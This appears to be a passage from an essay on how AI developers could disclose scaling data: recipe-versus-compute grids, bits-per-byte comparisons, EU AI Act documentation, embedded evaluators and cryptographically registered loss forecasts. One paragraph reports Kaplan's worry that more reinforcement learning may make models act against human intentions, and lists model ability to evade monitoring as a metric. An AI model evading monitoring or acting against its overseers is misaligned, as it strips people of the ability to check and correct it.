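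| New recipe | 2.079 | 1.902 | 0.177 |
| Fall from the new recipe | 0.021 | 0.029 | |

Outsiders normally see only the two flagship models, one trained with the old recipe at small scale and the other with the new recipe at large scale. The loss fell by 0.198 between them. Someone who attributed the whole drop to compute would estimate an exponent of 0.23, using a loss floor of 1.80.

The other two runs show that this is too high. With the old recipe, 100 times the compute would have lowered the loss by 0.169, an exponent of 0.18. Switching recipes at the small scale would have lowered it by 0.021. Together these account for 0.190 of the total reduction of 0.198, and the remaining 0.008 appears only when the developer changes both the recipe and the scale. The new recipe's own exponent is 0.22, so returns to scale have improved, but by less than the flagships suggest.

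The same losses can be used to calculate the efficiency gain in compute. At the small scale, the old recipe would need 1.5 units of compute to match what the new recipe achieves with 1. At the large scale, it would need 400 units to match what the new recipe achieves with 100, a multiplier of 4. In this example, the multiplier grows with scale whatever the loss floor is, but its size is less certain because it depends on the floor. With a floor of zero, the multiplier would be 1.7 at the small scale and 2.3 at the large scale.

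Raw differences in loss can hide this kind of growth because loss is harder to reduce near the floor. If the new recipe had lowered the loss by 0.021 at both scales, its multiplier would still have risen from 1.5 to 2.6 with a floor of 1.80.

Two of the four runs are flagships that the developer trains anyway, and the new recipe at small scale costs 1% as much as the new flagship. The old recipe at large scale costs as much as the new flagship and produces a worse model, so a developer would more likely extrapolate its loss from the old recipe's scaling curve. The developer could also run the whole comparison at smaller scales, but might then miss a gain that appears only in very large models.

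Finding the floor or detecting a shortfall also takes at least four scales for the recipe in question. With only two, a power law can fit the losses with any floor below them.

A grid can also separate other causes. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tested old and new model recipes with both old and new training text, and found a larger gain from the text than from the recipes. Adding the two separate effects accounted for 88% of the variation in benchmark scores, so the gain from the newer recipes did not depend much on the newer text. Patel and Han found losses hard to compare across different training texts, and a developer that changed its text between recipes would have the same problem.

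The easiest way to bias the comparison is to tune the learning rate carefully for the new recipe but reuse old settings for the old one, which exaggerates the gain. Publishing the comparison would tell competitors how large the developer's advantage is and whether it grows with scale. They would not learn how the developer achieved it, but knowing that a fourfold gain exists may be reason enough to look for the method.

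### Loss per byte on shared text

A different kind of disclosure would make losses comparable between companies. Tokenizers split the same text into different numbers of tokens, but the number of bytes stays the same. If L is the loss per token and b is the average number of bytes in a token, then

bits per byte = L / (b × ln 2)

Suppose the tokens behind GPT-4's loss of 0.91 averaged 4.00 bytes (an invented figure), which gives 0.328 bits per byte. If the tokens were 3% longer, an equally good model would have a loss of 0.937 per token but still 0.328 bits per byte. A developer could correct its existing curve by publishing the average bytes per token for each tokenizer, without releasing any text.

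Comparing companies also requires testing their models on the same text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, argue that a reasonable third party could easily assemble a shared set. Ivanov did something close to this for open models, but copyright kept him from publishing the text with his code. Other researchers can ask him for a copy or collect the text again, though a newly collected set may not be identical.

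Keeping a shared test set out of training data would be harder than assembling it. Developers may train on public text, even by accident, and a secret set would still become dated. A third party could collect new text every year, but it would need to run older models on each new set because the new text may be easier or harder to predict. It would also have to give every model the same amount of preceding text, since models predict better with more context.

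If developers reported loss on a shared test set, outsiders could compare a closed model with open models whose compute is public and estimate how much compute a public recipe would need to match it. They still could not infer how much compute the closed model itself used. The main drawback for the developer is that everyone could see whose base model predicts text best.

Developers might want to make their loss look lower to impress investors, or higher to comply with a limit on how low loss can go, which Pachocki has proposed. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme case of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It could be highly capable, but its loss on ordinary text would be infinite. They expect auditors to catch anything so obvious, but are less sure about a change of training objective or an odd tokenizer, where it may be unclear whether the developer is cheating.

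A developer that inflated its loss to stay within a limit would appear to have hit diminishing returns, so outsiders should be more suspicious of a flattening curve when the developer benefits from one.

### Size, data and compute in full

If developers published the parameter count (N), training tokens (D) and training compute (C) of every flagship model, outsiders would no longer have to guess at compute. They could also see how far each model departs from the compute-optimal split between parameters and data, and stop mistaking a small, heavily trained model for a failure of scaling.

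Disclosing the exact size of every model would not separate the effect of scale from that of efficiency, because each flagship would still have its own training recipe. A normalised curve for each recipe is more useful for judging returns.

Disclosing parameter and token counts is the most commercially damaging option for the developer. Rivals could use the number of active parameters to estimate what the model costs to run, and so its profit margin. The number of training tokens would give them some indication of how much usable text the company has collected or generated. A developer may have good commercial reasons to withhold these figures, but those reasons apply much less to ratios or normalised curves.

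### What researchers and developers ask for

Larsen and colleagues list four difficulties that Pachocki acknowledges in his proposal for shared standards based on loss: losses are hard to compare across companies, they don't correspond to specific abilities, they don't reflect progress outside pretraining, and nobody knows the floor, the lowest loss a model could reach. Larsen and colleagues are not very worried about the unknown floor, because they think developers should slow down now wherever it is, but it is one of the biggest problems for anyone measuring returns.

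Kaplan calls loss "an excellent research tool" but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. As 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports, he argues that developers could easily make a model's loss worse without weakening the model. He also warns that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may carry a greater risk of models acting against human intentions. Alongside loss, he wants developers to track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

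Kaplan and Pachocki disagree mainly about how much loss leaves out, and Ivanov's results give a rough answer for open models. Among open reasoning models whose base models had the same loss, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of that progress (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%) would not have shown up in base-model loss. Ivanov is unsure whether the share is similar for closed models. If it is, loss is important but not enough on its own, which is close to Kaplan's position. Pachocki's proposal also mentions other measurements, so the two disagree less than the headlines suggested.

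In a comment that thezvi quotes, METR's Cotra hoped other companies would follow OpenAI in publishing data. METR's analysis of the break, which she wrote with Denain and Cunningham, discusses what further data would help explain it. thezvi also called on Anthropic and Google to publish, and considered it fine if the numbers could not be compared across companies at first, because how they change within one family of models matters most.

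Davidson needs something that neither company's loss curve provides, which is the efficiency gain at constant compute. He wants to know whether AI systems that take over AI research could keep accelerating progress without more chips. In many models of this process, the answer depends on

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. In the 2 by 2 example, the forecast depends on the scale at which the recipes are compared. If research inputs doubled between the two recipes, the multiplier of 4, measured at the new flagship's scale, gives an r of ln 4/ln 2, or 2, which implies acceleration. The multiplier of 1.5, measured at the old scale, gives an r of 0.58, which implies a slowdown.

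Davidson thinks the real difference is small, because companies probably measure efficiency every few months and compute doesn't grow 100-fold in that time. He guesses that rumors of tenfold yearly efficiency gains come from comparing a new flagship with the old recipe's curve, the method that gives the higher figure. He asks AI companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

The requests differ partly because they serve different purposes. A limit on loss applies whether a model reached that loss through more compute or a better recipe, so Pachocki doesn't need to separate the two. Forecasters need to separate them because compute may grow and recipes may improve at very different rates in the future.

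### Regulators, the transparency index and embedded evaluators

Some of this information already reaches people outside the companies. The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the number of parameters and the compute used in training. The European Commission's AI Office and national authorities can request this documentation but must keep it confidential. Companies that build products on a model are entitled to a shorter document that includes the number of parameters but not the compute, though developers can still protect trade secrets.

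The public gets much less information. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission has to publish a list of the models in this category. By Epoch AI's estimate, GPT-4 passed that threshold in 2023, so readers learn almost nothing about a new flagship model from its place on the list.

The Act's list of required documentation does not include pretraining loss. But since OpenAI and Anthropic have now published losses, the AI Office could in principle request the compute for each released model and draw the chart of loss against FLOP that Raschka asked for. The Office could not publish the chart. The chart would also have gaps, because models already on the market when the documentation duties began in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, and models that a company only uses internally may not be covered.

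The Foundation Model Transparency Index relies on public pressure instead of law, and its 2025 edition showed that this has had little success in getting companies to disclose training compute. Because the index covers one flagship model per company, even a full score on compute would add only one data point to each company's curve.

Evaluators who work inside the companies could see far more. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) describes giving six METR staff members access similar to employees' access. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announces agreements with METR and three other organizations that let OpenAI redact confidential information and request delays.

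Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it could say whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended heavily on redacted material. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help its rivals move faster. A scaling curve or an efficiency multiplier could easily be such a detail.

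METR also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers had to trust its judgment as well as its honesty. They would need much less trust in a reviewer who only checked a calculation that everyone had agreed on beforehand.

### What a confidential reviewer could certify

The most useful calculation of this kind would test whether a new model met a forecast. OpenAI made and checked its own forecasts for GPT-4. A reviewer could do the same and publish whether the model met the forecast, without releasing any loss or FLOP figures.

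Before training, the developer would give the reviewer a predicted curve, a tolerance, the test text and a rule for counting compute. It would also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the forecast, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the forecast. After training, the reviewer would check the developer's logs, calculate the result and announce whether the model met the forecast.

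The forecast has to be a curve because a training run may not use the planned amount of compute. Suppose the developer registers L = 1.80 + 0.30·C^(−0.18), with a tolerance of 0.010, plans to use 100 units of compute and gets a loss of 1.950. The model fell short of the forecast if the run used all 100 units, but it matched the curve if the developer stopped at 47. If the developer had forecast only the loss at 100 units, both runs would have counted as failures.

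The reviewer should also say which recipe the forecast describes. For example, the old recipe's curve might predict a loss of 1.931 for the new flagship, while small runs with the new recipe predict 1.885. If the model gets 1.902, it does better than the old trend but worse than the new recipe's forecast. A company could truthfully advertise only the first comparison, so the reviewer should test and report both.

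Even a coarse statement about compute could settle a dispute. For the three models with losses of 2.30, 2.10 and 2.00, the break-even compute ratio was between 4.0 and 5.6 for exponents between 0.10 and 0.20. The reviewer would only have to say whether the newest model's ratio was below 4.0, above 5.6 or in between. Competitors would learn little, but outsiders who accept that range of exponents would know whether there was a shortfall.

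Developers could still game such a system by registering a pessimistic forecast or a very wide tolerance, by registering several forecasts and revealing only the best, or by abandoning a run that was going badly before it counted. The reviewer can limit this by checking that the curve also fits earlier models, comparing it with the forecast the developer used to plan the run, and reporting how many large runs the developer started and how many it finished.

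The "assurance checklist" described in METR's *Progress Report* (2025) is a modest precedent for asking a developer to vouch for what outsiders can't see. METR used it when evaluating GPT-5, and OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its measurements of the model were not misleading. Those answers were OpenAI's own statements, though, whereas a forecast certificate would need access to training logs and the base model.

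The reviewer would also have to announce by a fixed date whether each registered run met its forecast, missed it or was abandoned, and the company could not be allowed to redact that outcome. The current agreements seem less strict. If a company can redact or delay an unfavorable result, readers can't tell a missed forecast from a late report.
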